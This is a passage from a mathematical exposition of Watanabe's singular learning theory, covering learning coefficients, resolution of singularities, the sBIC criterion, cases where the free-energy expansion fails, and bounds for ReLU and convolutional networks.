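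Watanabe's expansion uses the loss at the unknown $w_0$, whereas BIC uses the loss at the best-fitting $\hat w$. On a bounded parameter set, replacing $w_0$ with $\hat w$ changes only the bounded remainder, but the change can still be large. Watanabe shows that $nL_n(w_0) - nL_n(\hat w)$ averages about $d/2$ when a regular model contains the true distribution, and much more in singular cases.

When the truth is realisable, the same coefficient sets the Bayesian generalisation error:

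$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac1n\right),$$

where $o(1/n)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $1/n$. The chain rule makes this plausible, since one more example raises $\lambda\log n$ by about $\lambda/n$. It isn't a proof, because a bounded remainder could still jump between $n$ and $n+1$. In his first paper on the theorem, published in 1999, Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines*, therefore derived the formula only on the assumption that the generalisation error has an expansion of this kind. He later proved it without that assumption.

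For our two-weight network, the expected error is about $1/(2n)$, half that of a regular model with two parameters. If we predict with a single best-fitting or most probable parameter setting instead, Murfet and colleagues give the error as $C/n$, where $C$ is generally larger than $\lambda$ in a singular model. In a regular model both constants are $d/2$.

### From volume to free energy

The first step of the proof is to take the loss at $w_0$ out of the integral:

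$$Z_n = e^{-nL_n(w_0)}\int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nK_n(w)}\,dw, \qquad K_n(w) = L_n(w) - L_n(w_0) .$$

The average of $K_n(w)$ over data sets is $K(w)$. If we ignore the noise for now and replace $K_n(w)$ with $K(w)$, the integrand is close to $\varphi(w)$ where $K(w)$ is far below $1/n$, and negligible where $K(w)$ is far above it. The integral is therefore $V(1/n)$ up to a constant factor. Its negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant, which gives the $\log n$ and $\log\log n$ terms in the theorem.

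In the two-weight network, $K\le\varepsilon$ means $|ab|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, $b$ can take any value if $a\le\sqrt\varepsilon$, and otherwise it can go up to $\sqrt\varepsilon/a$. The area in that quarter is $\sqrt\varepsilon + \int_{\sqrt\varepsilon}^1 (\sqrt\varepsilon/a)\,da$, so the total area is

$$4\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

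Dividing by 4, the area of the square, gives $V(\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $V(\varepsilon)$ is 0.8 per cent of the prior mass. For a regular model with $K = a^2+b^2$ on the same square, it would be about a ten-thousandth of that.

**The zeta function.** For most models nobody can compute the volume directly. Watanabe instead reads the exponents from the function

$$\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z\,\varphi(w)\,dw = \int_0^\infty t^z\,V'(t)\,dt .$$

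If $V'(t)$ behaves like $t^{\lambda-1}(\log\frac1t)^{m-1}$ near zero, the second integral contains

$$\int_0^1 t^{z+\lambda-1}\left(\log\tfrac1t\right)^{m-1}dt = \frac{(m-1)!}{(z+\lambda)^m} .$$

The zeta function has a pole of order $m$ at $z=-\lambda$. Parts of the volume that shrink faster give poles further to the left, so the largest pole gives $\lambda$. An inverse transform recovers the volume from the poles.

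For the two-weight network, leaving out the constant prior density of $\frac14$, the integral splits into two equal factors:

$$\int_{-1}^{1}\!\int_{-1}^{1}(a^2b^2)^z\,da\,db = \left(\frac{2}{2z+1}\right)^2 = \frac{4}{(2z+1)^2} .$$

The only pole is at $z=-\frac12$ and has order two. Hence $\lambda = \frac12$ and $m=2$, while BIC uses $d/2 = 1$.

**Resolution of singularities.** The integral was easy because $a^2b^2$ is a product of powers. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of coordinates can bring any analytic $K$ into this form near its zeros. Finitely many patches, each with its own map $w = g(u)$, cover the best parameters, and in each patch

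$$K(g(u)) = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad \varphi(g(u))\,|g'(u)| = b(u)\,|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}| ,$$

where $b(u)$ is positive and $|g'(u)|$ is the factor by which the map stretches volume. The zeta function then splits into one-dimensional integrals of $|u_j|^{2k_jz+h_j}$, each with its largest pole at $-(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. So

$$\lambda = \min_j\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}$$

over all coordinates and patches, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain this minimum. For $a^2b^2$ the original coordinates already work. Both have $k=1$ and $h=0$, so both give $\frac12$.

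The regular function $a^2+b^2$ is not a product, so it does need a new map. Setting $a=u$ and $b=uv$ turns it into $u^2(1+v^2)$, and the map stretches area by $|u|$. Now $k=1$ and $h=1$ for $u$, which gives $\lambda = 1 = d/2$, as it should. (The factor $1+v^2$ is never zero, so it doesn't affect the pole.)

Watanabe works through a small neural network with three parameters and $K = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$, where resolving the singularity takes four coordinate patches. In one patch, substituting $c = ab(bv-1)$ replaces $c$ with a new coordinate $v$, so that $K = a^2b^4(1+v^2)$ and the volume factor is $|ab^2|$. The exponents of $a$ then give $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and those of $b$ give $(2+1)/4 = \frac34$. No other patch gives a smaller value, so $\lambda = \frac34$, half of BIC's $\frac32$.

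Two rules can save much of this work. If $K$ is a sum of functions of separate groups of parameters, their learning coefficients add. If $K$ is a product of such functions, its learning coefficient is the smallest of theirs. For example, $a^2$ and $b^2$ each have $\lambda=\frac12$, so $a^2+b^2$ has $\lambda=1$ and $a^2b^2$ has $\lambda=\frac12$.

**The noise.** It remains to justify replacing $K_n$ with $K$. For the two-weight network we can write the difference out. When the outputs $y_i$ are pure noise,

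$$nK_n = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\big[(y_i - abx_i)^2 - y_i^2\big] \approx n\,a^2b^2 - \sqrt n\,ab\,\xi_n, \qquad \xi_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_iy_i .$$

The variable $\xi_n$ is approximately normal with variance 2, however large $n$ is. In the region that contributes most to the integral, $\sqrt n\,|ab|$ is of order one, so the noise multiplies the integral by a bounded random factor and changes only the $O_p(1)$ term.

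Resolution makes the same argument possible for other models. We want to write the noise as $\sqrt{nK}$ times a well-behaved term, but dividing by $\sqrt K$ can give $0/0$ at a singularity. In the new coordinates, the log-likelihood ratio contains the factor $u_1^{k_1}\cdots u_d^{k_d}$, which equals $\sqrt K$ up to sign. Dividing the noise by $\sqrt n$ times this factor leaves a term that converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal.

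For the average free energy, Watanabe had a shorter argument that squeezes it between two bounds. Jensen's inequality shows that noise can't raise the average excess over $nS$ above $-\log\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$. In the other direction, he found a random variable $A$ with a bounded mean square such that

$$nK_n \ge nK - A\sqrt{nK} \ge \tfrac12\big(nK - A^2\big) .$$

The lower bound therefore involves the same integral with $n/2$ in place of $n$, which changes its logarithm by at most a constant, so the terms that grow with $n$ are the same in both bounds.

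### How far BIC is off

With a million examples, $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ is $6.9-2.6 = 4.3$ nats for the two-weight network, while BIC's penalty is 13.8 nats. Based on these terms alone, BIC understates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 14,000. The noise-free integral gives 4.96 nats, so the expansion is off by less than one nat even without its constant term.

The integral also shows that the posterior concentrates near the origin. Again ignoring noise, about 42 per cent of its mass lies in the central square $|a|,|b|\le0.1$, which takes up one per cent of the parameter space. This share rises towards one only logarithmically as $n$ grows.

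Drton and Plummer checked the expansion by simulation on a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, whose three parameters are the mixing weight and the two means. They generated 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes $n$ from 50 to 100 and estimated each marginal likelihood from ten million draws from the prior. They then measured the slope, against $\log n$, of twice the log ratio of the marginal likelihood to the true likelihood. When the data came from two well-separated normals, the slope was $-2.98$, close to the $-3$ that BIC predicts. When the data came from a single normal, the slope was $-1.62$. BIC still predicts $-3$ in this case, while the learning coefficient is $\frac34$, which gives $-1.5$. The leading term was therefore a good guide even at these small sample sizes, though the model had only three parameters.

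### Which learning coefficients are known

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them by hand is hard. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes exact values as "generally unavailable except in a few exceptional cases".

One of these cases is matrix factorisation, in which the model is a product of two matrices. Statisticians call it reduced-rank regression when the product maps inputs to outputs, since the inner dimension limits the rank. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found $\lambda$ for every size and rank in 2005. Drton and Plummer list the values for three inputs and five outputs:

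| Rank allowed | Half the parameter count | λ, true rank 0 | λ, true rank 1 | λ, true rank 2 | λ, true rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3/2 | 7/2 | | |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 9/2 | 6 | |
| 3 | 12 | 9/2 | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 |

Analysts who use BIC for this model usually count the dimensions of the set of matrices rather than every entry of the two factors. This makes the penalty correct when the true rank equals the maximum allowed. When the true rank is lower, the penalty is still too large, which may explain why, in simulations, BIC tends to choose ranks that are too small.

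A deep linear network multiplies more than two matrices, with no nonlinear activation between them. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives $\lambda$ and $m$ for any depth and any widths, provided the true map is one that the network can represent. The general formula depends on which layers are narrowest. If all $L$ layers have width $N$ and no biases, the true map has rank $r$, and $L$ is at least $N-r$, it reduces to

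$$\lambda = \frac{N^2}{2} - \frac{(N-r)(N-r-1)}{4} .$$

For width ten and a true map of full rank, $\lambda$ is 50 at every depth, half the number of entries in the product matrix. If the true map is zero, $\lambda$ is 50 with one layer, 37.5 with two, 33.5 with three, and 27.5 with ten or more. The ten-layer network has ten times as many parameters as the one-layer network, but when the true map is zero, its learning coefficient is only a little over half as large. By the formula for $\mathbb{E}[G_n]$, it therefore predicts better in that case, given enough data.

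Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large network by training few parameters. It freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, approximated the surrounding network as linear in the correction. They proved that the learning coefficient $\lambda$ then equals the value for reduced-rank regression if the data can distinguish all the relevant low-rank changes. For a 1000 × 1000 matrix and a correction of rank 8, half the parameter count is 8,000, while $\lambda$ is 7,968 if the ideal correction has rank 8 and 3,992 if no correction is needed. When the data cannot distinguish some of the changes, $\lambda$ also depends on the frozen network, so the adapted layer alone does not determine it.

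Constraints on the parameters can also make $\lambda$ harder to find. In non-negative matrix factorisation, where no entry may be negative, researchers have exact values only for special cases. Hayashi, Maeda and Esaki (2026) found one such value in *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference*. If the true $M\times N$ matrix has rank $r$ and is a product of two strictly positive matrices with inner dimension $r$, and the model uses the same inner dimension, then $\lambda = r(M+N-r)/2$. For models with larger inner dimensions, they proved an upper bound on $\lambda$.

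*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the learning coefficient $\lambda$ of a two-parameter model near any chosen optimum, as long as $K$ behaves like a polynomial there. The algorithm plots the exponents of each term as a point in the plane and draws the Newton polygon, which is the lower-left boundary of the region above and to the right of these points. If the diagonal meets this boundary at $(\delta,\delta)$, then in favourable coordinates $\lambda = 1/\delta$. For example, the single term $a^2b^2$ gives the point $(2,2)$, so $\lambda=\frac12$.

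The recipe gives the wrong $\lambda$ in some coordinates. For $(a-b)^2$ it gives 1, but substituting $u=a-b$ shows that the correct value is $\frac12$. Earlier versions of the method could repeat such substitutions forever, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved that finitely many are enough. They applied the algorithm to networks with power-function activations and weights repeated across layers, and found that $\lambda$ can fall as layers are added, much as it does in deep linear networks.

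Much less is known about ordinary nonlinear networks. For the two-unit network $a\tanh(bx)+c\tanh(dx)$ with a true function of zero, Watanabe found $\lambda=\frac23$, a third of the value of 2 that BIC uses. Aoyagi also treats networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. But *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning in Wide Neural Networks* (2026) describes how $\lambda$ depends on network size as unknown in general, and relies on an upper bound that is tight for one input and one output. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) also gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. An upper bound on $\lambda$ is enough to show that BIC's penalty is too large, but not to rank two networks by free energy.

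### When the truth is unknown

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the true distribution as well as on the model, so even a complete list of coefficients would be difficult to use in practice. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives the simple example of a network with one hidden unit and activation $x^r$, with $r \geq 2$, which computes $ba^rx^r$. If the true function is zero, $\lambda = 1/(2r)$, but if it is any other function that the network can represent with weights inside the allowed range, however close to zero, $\lambda = \frac12$.

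Because of this jump, we can't simply estimate the truth and look up the matching $\lambda$. An estimate from noisy data will almost never be exactly zero, or have exactly the reduced rank, so we would nearly always look up the larger value. In reduced-rank regression the method is also circular, because we need the true rank to compute the free energy we want to use to choose the rank.

Drton and Plummer get around this with the singular Bayesian information criterion, or sBIC. It applies to a finite collection of models, some contained in others, such as mixtures with one, two or three components. Write $\hat P_i$ for the maximum likelihood of model $i$. If the truth lies in a smaller model $j$ inside it, and in nothing smaller still, Watanabe's expansion suggests approximating the marginal likelihood of model $i$ by

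$$Z_{ij} = \hat P_i\,\frac{(\log n)^{m_{ij}-1}}{n^{\lambda_{ij}}} .$$

We don't know which $j$ is right, so sBIC averages over them, weighting each by how probable model $j$ is given the data. With equal prior probabilities, those weights are proportional to the marginal likelihoods that we are trying to find. Drton and Plummer therefore put the unknown approximations $\hat Z$ on both sides:

$$\hat Z_i = \frac{\sum_{j\le i} Z_{ij}\,\hat Z_j}{\sum_{j\le i}\hat Z_j} ,$$

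where $j\le i$ means that model $j$ is contained in model $i$ or equal to it. They proved that these equations have exactly one positive solution. We can find it by starting with the smallest model, where sBIC equals BIC, and solving one quadratic equation for each larger model.

Suppose we have 100 data points and want to choose between a single normal distribution and a mixture of two. The coefficients are $\lambda_{11}=\frac12$, $\lambda_{21}=\frac34$ and $\lambda_{22}=\frac32$, all with multiplicity one. All values below are in units of the single normal's maximum likelihood, so $\hat Z_1 = 100^{-1/2} = 0.1$. If the mixture raises the maximum log-likelihood by 1, then $Z_{21}=0.086$ and $Z_{22}=0.0027$, and the quadratic gives $\hat Z_2 = 0.056$. The mixture then has a posterior probability of 36 per cent, against less than 3 per cent under BIC. If the mixture instead raises the maximum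 log-likelihood by 10, the evidence for two components is strong. $\hat Z_2$ is then 24.7 and BIC's value is 22.0, so the two criteria nearly agree.

The penalty in sBIC is never larger than BIC's. Drton and Plummer proved that, for each model that contains the truth, $\log \hat Z_i$ differs from the logarithm of the true marginal likelihood by a bounded amount. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the likelihood ratios between these models are bounded. BIC's error is bounded in this way only for regular models.

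To use sBIC, we must first work out every $\lambda_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, object that this limits the problems to which sBIC applies. Drton and Plummer allow upper bounds in place of exact values, which helps with some mixtures. For a deep nonlinear network, though, we would need coefficients or good bounds for every smaller network inside it, as well as the maximum likelihood of each. Watanabe's own criterion, WBIC, doesn't need these coefficients because it uses samples from a tempered posterior instead.

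## When does Watanabe's expansion fail even with unlimited data?

Watanabe's theorem allows any number of parameter values to give the best distribution, but it does make assumptions about the data, the model and the prior. Neural networks satisfy only some of them.

| Assumption | Do neural networks meet it? |
|---|---|
| The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution | Roughly, for separate images or documents, but not for successive words of a text or frames of a video |
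| The parameter set is closed and bounded | No, if the weights can take any value, as under a Gaussian prior |
| The log-likelihood ratio is analytic in the parameters | Yes with tanh or sigmoid units, no with ReLU units |
| The prior is smooth, and where it reaches zero it does so as an analytic function would | Yes, for the usual Gaussian and uniform priors |
| The model has relatively finite variance | Yes, if some setting of the weights gives the true distribution exactly; otherwise there is no guarantee |

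If the words within a document are dependent but the documents are independent of one another, we can treat each document as one example, though $n$ is then much smaller than the number of words. This doesn't help with a single long sequence, and Watanabe describes the methods for evaluating models on dependent data as "not yet fully constructed". The condition on the prior causes less trouble. If the prior density is zero or infinite at the best parameters, the value of $\lambda$ can change, and it then depends on the constants in the prior.

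Relatively finite variance needs a closer look. Let $w_0$ be a best parameter and write

$$f(x,w) = \log\frac{p(x \mid w_0)}{p(x \mid w)} .$$

Let $f$ be the log-likelihood of a best parameter $w_0$ minus that of $w$ on a single example, with expectations taken over the true distribution. The condition requires a constant $c$ such that $\mathbb{E}[f^2] \le c\,\mathbb{E}[f]$ for every $w$ and every $w_0$. Over $n$ examples, the log-likelihood of $w_0$ exceeds that of $w$ by $n\mathbb{E}[f]$ on average, with random fluctuations no larger than about $\sqrt{n\mathbb{E}[f^2]}$. The parameters that contribute most to the marginal likelihood have an average excess of around one nat or less. The condition ensures that the fluctuations at these parameters are also of order one, so they affect only the bounded remainder of the expansion.

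### Two distributions that fit equally well

Suppose $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both best parameters but give different distributions. The log-likelihood ratio between them has mean $L(w_2) - L(w_1) = 0$, where $L(w)$ is the expected log loss. Its second moment is positive because the distributions differ, so no constant $c$ satisfies the condition.

A coin shows what happens instead. Let the coin be fair, and let the model allow only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.7, with prior probability ½ each. Both have the same expected log loss, $L_0 = -\frac12\log 0.21 \approx 0.78$. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, averaging the two likelihoods gives

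$$F_n = nL_0 - \log\cosh\!\left[\left(k-\tfrac n2\right)\log\tfrac73\right] .$$

A fair coin almost never gives exactly $n/2$ heads. The surplus or deficit $|k-n/2|$ averages about $\sqrt{n/2\pi}$, and each extra head improves the log-likelihood of 0.7 by $\log\frac73$ relative to $nL_0$. Extra tails do the same for 0.3. One of the two values therefore fits the data better than expected, and the marginal likelihood, being an average, is at least half the larger likelihood. For large $n$,

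$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] \approx nL_0 - \mu\sqrt n + \log 2, \qquad \mu = \frac{\log(7/3)}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.34 .$$

At $n = 10{,}000$ the new term is 34 nats. Watanabe's formula has no term of this size apart from $nL_0$. (There is no $\log n$ term here because the model has no continuous parameter to learn.)

More data also make the model's predictions worse. Before any tosses, the model gives heads the correct probability of one half, so its generalisation error is zero. As tosses accumulate, the posterior settles on one of the two wrong values. With 5,010 heads in 10,000 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.7 are 23 million to one. The expected generalisation error is about 0.071 after 100 tosses and 0.085 after 10,000, and it approaches 0.087, the divergence from the fair coin to either allowed value.

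Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the lower loss at small sample sizes to the posterior's ability to move to whichever distribution the data happen to favour. That explains the lower free energy, which is computed from the training data, but not the better predictions of new tosses, which are equally likely to be heads or tails regardless of earlier tosses. In the coin example, the predictive gain comes from data sets where the posterior stays split between 0.3 and 0.7, because averaging the two gives a prediction closer to one half than either value alone. Both values keep at least five per cent of the posterior in 24 per cent of data sets at $n = 100$, but in only 2.4 per cent at $n = 10{,}000$. This share and the average gain both shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

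### The replacement for the expansion

Nagayasu and Watanabe proved that the same thing happens in general when there are finitely many best distributions and the variance condition holds in a region around each one. The average free energy is then

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] = nL_0 + \hat\lambda\log n - \mu\sqrt n - (\hat m-1)\log\log n + O(1) .$$

If the generalisation error has an asymptotic expansion, it follows that

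$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] + S = L_0 - \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the true distribution. The numbers $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat m$ are averages of the learning coefficients and multiplicities of the separate regions, weighted by how often each region's best distribution fits the data best.

The proof divides the marginal likelihood into one integral per region. Watanabe's theorem applies to each integral, with the training loss $L_n(w_{0i})$ of that region's best parameter in the leading term. These training losses have the same expected value, but by the central limit theorem they differ from it by random amounts of order $1/\sqrt n$. The leading term multiplies these differences by $n$, which makes them of order $\sqrt n$, so the region with the lowest training loss usually dominates the sum. The constant $\mu$ is the expected maximum of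 the corresponding normal variables. For two best distributions it equals $\sqrt{V/2\pi}$, where $V$ is the variance of their log-likelihood ratio on a single example. For the coin, $V = (\log\frac73)^2$, which gives the value of $\mu$ found above.

The proof also shows how much of Watanabe's formula we can keep. For a single data set, the free energy is still

$$F_n = n\min_i L_n(w_{0i}) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

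with $\lambda$ and $m$ taken from the region that fits best. The formula fails if we use an arbitrary best parameter $w_0$, or if we replace the training loss by its expected value. In the coin example, $F_n$ never exceeds minus the log-likelihood of the better-fitting value by more than $\log 2$. The link between $\lambda$ and prediction suffers more, because $\lambda/n$ is no longer the leading correction to the generalisation error.

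Nagayasu and Watanabe tested the free-energy formula on a sigmoid unit, $\sigma(ax+b)$. The inputs are uniform between $-2$ and 2. The target rises from 0 to 1 between $-2$ and $-1$, stays at 1, and returns to 0 between 1 and 2. The two best fits are mirror images, at $(a,b)\approx(5.13, 7.71)$ and $(-5.13, 7.71)$. The loss curves upward quadratically in every direction around each, so $\hat\lambda = 1$ and $\hat m = 1$.

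With noise of standard deviation 0.2, $\mu$ is about 1.8. At $n = 600$ the new term is therefore about 43 nats, while $\log n$ is only 6.4. They averaged the free energy over between 10,000 and 60,000 simulated data sets at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 600. The difference between simulation and formula stayed roughly constant, as it should if only the bounded term is missing. (The prior printed in the paper allows only positive $a$, which would exclude the second optimum, but this looks like a misprint.)

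The evidence that predictions get worse is weaker. Nagayasu fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to data drawn from four normal distributions centred on the corners of a square. Rotating a best fit by 90 degrees gives an equally good fit that is generally different. The average loss on new data rose from 2.569 with 100 examples to 2.586 with 500, but each figure had a standard error of about 0.01, so the rise is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference.

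### A single best distribution can also fail

The variance condition can fail even when the best distribution is unique. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, traced this to how quickly the loss rises as the model moves away from the best distribution $p_0$. He called a problem renormalisable if, for some positive constant $A$ and all parameters whose distributions are close to $p_0$,

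$$L(w) - L_0 \ge A\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0 \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid w)\big) .$$

The inequality requires any change in the distribution to cause at least a proportional increase in the loss. If the model can represent the truth (the realisable case), $p_0$ is the true distribution and the two sides are equal with $A = 1$. The inequality also holds when there is a single best parameter with an invertible Hessian, since both sides are then roughly quadratic. Only a model that is both misspecified and singular at its best parameters can violate it.

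Watanabe's example is a normal distribution in the plane with variance 1 in each direction. The true mean is the origin, and the model restricts the mean to the curve $\big(a, \sqrt{a^4-a^2+1}\big)$. The squared distance from the origin to a point on this curve is $a^4+1$, so

$$K(a) = \tfrac12(a^4+1),$$

with a single minimum at $a=0$. Near that minimum the curve almost follows the unit circle, and all points on the circle are equally far from the truth. Moving along the curve changes the model's distribution by a divergence of about $a^2/2$ but raises the loss by only $a^4/2$. For small $a$, no constant $A$ can make up the difference.

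Summed over $n$ examples, the loss rises by $na^4/2$, while the noise in the data changes it by about $\sqrt n\,a\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is a standard normal variable. The two balance when $a$ is of order $n^{-1/6}$, and both are then of order $n^{1/3}$. The noise therefore shifts the posterior slightly to one side of the best parameter, and the free energy falls below $nL_0$ by order $n^{1/3}$. The corresponding change in expected predictive loss is of order $n^{-2/3}$, which exceeds $\lambda/n$ for large $n$.

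Watanabe found that in this example, a single parameter drawn from the posterior predicts worse than the best parameter by an amount of order $n^{-2/3}$. Averaging the predictions more than offsets this, so the Bayesian predictive distribution has an expected loss slightly below $L_0$. He also showed that his widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which adds a measure of posterior variance to the training loss, still estimates the predictive loss correctly to leading order. Nagayasu leaves open whether WAIC works when there are several best distributions.

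### How likely are these failures in a real network?

No real network represents its data exactly, and networks are singular, so neither of the simple guarantees of relatively finite variance applies. But the expansion can still hold for a misspecified, singular model. Take the two-weight network $f(x) = abx$ again, with inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, and let the true function be $x^2$. The network's best output is zero everywhere, as when the target was pure noise. The excess loss is still $a^2b^2$, which is also the divergence from the best distribution, so relatively finite variance holds and $\lambda$ is still ½.

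This example works because the functions $cx$ with $|c|\le1$ form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in it. With normally distributed noise, the best fit is the function in the set closest to the truth in mean square. In a closed convex set this function is unique, and moving away from it raises the squared error by at least the squared distance moved. That rules out both ties and Watanabe's near-circular curve. The functions of a fixed-size network generally don't form a convex set, because averaging two networks may require the hidden units of both. Both failures are therefore possible for networks, though not necessarily common.

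An exact tie in expected loss between different distributions would normally be a coincidence. Nagayasu identifies one way it could arise systematically, which is when the data have a symmetry that the best-fitting model lacks. Suppose that photographs and their mirror images are equally common, and that a small network does best by relying on features from one side of the picture. If the network can also compute the mirror image of the function it learned, the two versions have exactly the same expected loss. A larger network might use both sides and remove the tie.

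Near-ties are more plausible than exact ones, and with limited data they have much the same effect. If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.501, then 0.7 would be the unique best value and Watanabe's expansion would eventually hold. But it would take about 250,000 tosses for the expected log-likelihood advantage of 0.7 over 0.3 to become as large as the random fluctuations.

A tie should matter less in a network that fits well. If the divergence from the truth to each of two best distributions is a small value $K_0$, the variance of their log-likelihood ratio is at most about $8K_0$, which limits $\mu$ to about $1.1\sqrt{K_0}$. With $K_0 = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the term $\mu/(2\sqrt n)$ overtakes the usual $\lambda/n$ only after at least 300 million examples. The √n effect should therefore matter most for small models that fit badly, like the ones in the simulations.

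Nagayasu notes that a rising test loss could be a sign that the model is too small or does not capture a symmetry. He also compares it with deep double descent, in which test error can rise as training data are added, but says the connection is unclear. A rise can also have other causes when a network has too little data for its number of parameters.

### ReLU networks

The analyticity assumption fails more routinely. A ReLU unit has a kink where its input crosses zero, so a network's output and log-likelihood have kinks as functions of the weights. No power series can represent a function at a kink, but Hironaka's theorem, as Watanabe uses it, requires a power series. His proof therefore doesn't establish the expansion for ReLU networks. $\lambda$ can still be meaningful for them, because Watanabe's definition through the zeta function also covers an average loss that is piecewise analytic.

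Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, proved an upper bound instead. They assume that the data come from a ReLU network with added normal noise, and that the model is a ReLU network with at least as many layers and enough units in each. If the inputs are bounded,

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] \le nS + \frac{d^*}{2}\log n + C,$$

where $d^*$ is the number of parameters in the true network and $C$ is a constant. Suppose that the true network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, so that $d^* = 61$. A model with three hidden layers of 100 units has 21,401 parameters, and BIC would charge $10{,}700\log n$ for them. The bound is $30.5\log n$, and it stays the same if we add more layers.

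The proof starts from the upper bound that Watanabe also used, $nS - \log\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$, and doesn't need to resolve any singularities. The bound can only rise if we integrate over a smaller region. Nagayasu and Watanabe choose one where the model closely matches the true network. Strongly negative biases switch off the spare units in the first hidden layer, and negative weights and biases do the same in later layers, so the other weights of these units can vary freely. Extra layers pass the signal on. Only $d^*$ parameters have to be within about $1/\sqrt n$ of particular values, which makes the region's volume proportional to $n^{-d^*/2}$. Throughout the region $K$ is at most a constant divided by $n$, so $e^{-nK}$ stays above a positive constant.

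If the inputs are unbounded and can be negative, no fixed bias can switch off a first-layer unit for every input, so the bound grows with the number of spare units in that layer. With bounded inputs, the result implies that the generalisation error is at most about $d^*/(2n)$, provided the error has an asymptotic expansion, but the bound doesn't prove that this expansion exists. The bound also assumes a realisable truth, so it doesn't cover the ties and near-ties of misspecified networks.

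Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, behave differently when they have too many layers. In a fully connected network, a later layer can undo a linear transformation made by an earlier one, which leaves the weights in between some freedom. Convolutions lack this flexibility. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, proved that for 3 × 3 filters the upper bound on the coefficient of $\log n$ is

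$$\frac12\Big[d^* + (\text{number of extra layers})\times(9H+1)H\Big],$$

where $H$ is the number of filters in the last convolutional layer of the true network. With skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, the bound returns to $d^*/2$. The extra layers can then output zero while the skip connections carry the signal past them.

They tested these bounds on 4 × 4 images in two classes, using a small trained network with two convolutional layers as the truth. They sampled weights by Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise, and measured the generalisation error over ten runs for each model:

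| Convolutional layers in the model | Skip connections | n × measured error | Upper bound | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 16.0 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | no | 10.0 | 32 | 99 |
| 4 | no | 58.4 | 51 | 173 |
| 3 | yes | 11.4 | 13 | 99 |
| 4 | yes | 15.6 | 13 | 173 |

All the errors are well below half the parameter count, and with skip connections they hardly depend on depth. But three of the five exceed the theoretical upper bound, one of them by about three standard errors. Nagayasu and Watanabe suspect that the sampler did not run long enough to reach the true posterior. That is plausible, but if so, the experiment supports the general pattern more than the exact bounds.

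### Unbounded weights

The same experiment used Gaussian priors, which allow weights of any size, although the theorem assumes a bounded parameter set. *The Local Learning Coefficient*, which applies Watanabe's theory to large networks, makes the same assumption. Violating it often doesn't matter. For example, if we replace the uniform prior on a square with independent Gaussian priors on the two weights of $f(x)=abx$, the lines of best parameters become infinitely long, but the volume of near-optimal parameters still shrinks as $\sqrt\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda$ and $m$ are unchanged.

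Unbounded weights matter when there is no finite best parameter. Take a classifier with one weight, which gives the label 1 a probability of $\sigma(wx)$. Let the inputs be uniform between $-1$ and 1, and let the label be 1 exactly when $x$ is positive. A larger weight always makes the classifier more confident and brings it closer to the truth. For large $w$,

$$K(w) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{12\,w} \approx \frac{0.82}{w},$$

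which approaches zero but never reaches it. Under a standard normal prior, the probability that $K(w)\le\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-0.34/\varepsilon^2}$. This is faster than any power of $\varepsilon$, so there is no learning coefficient.

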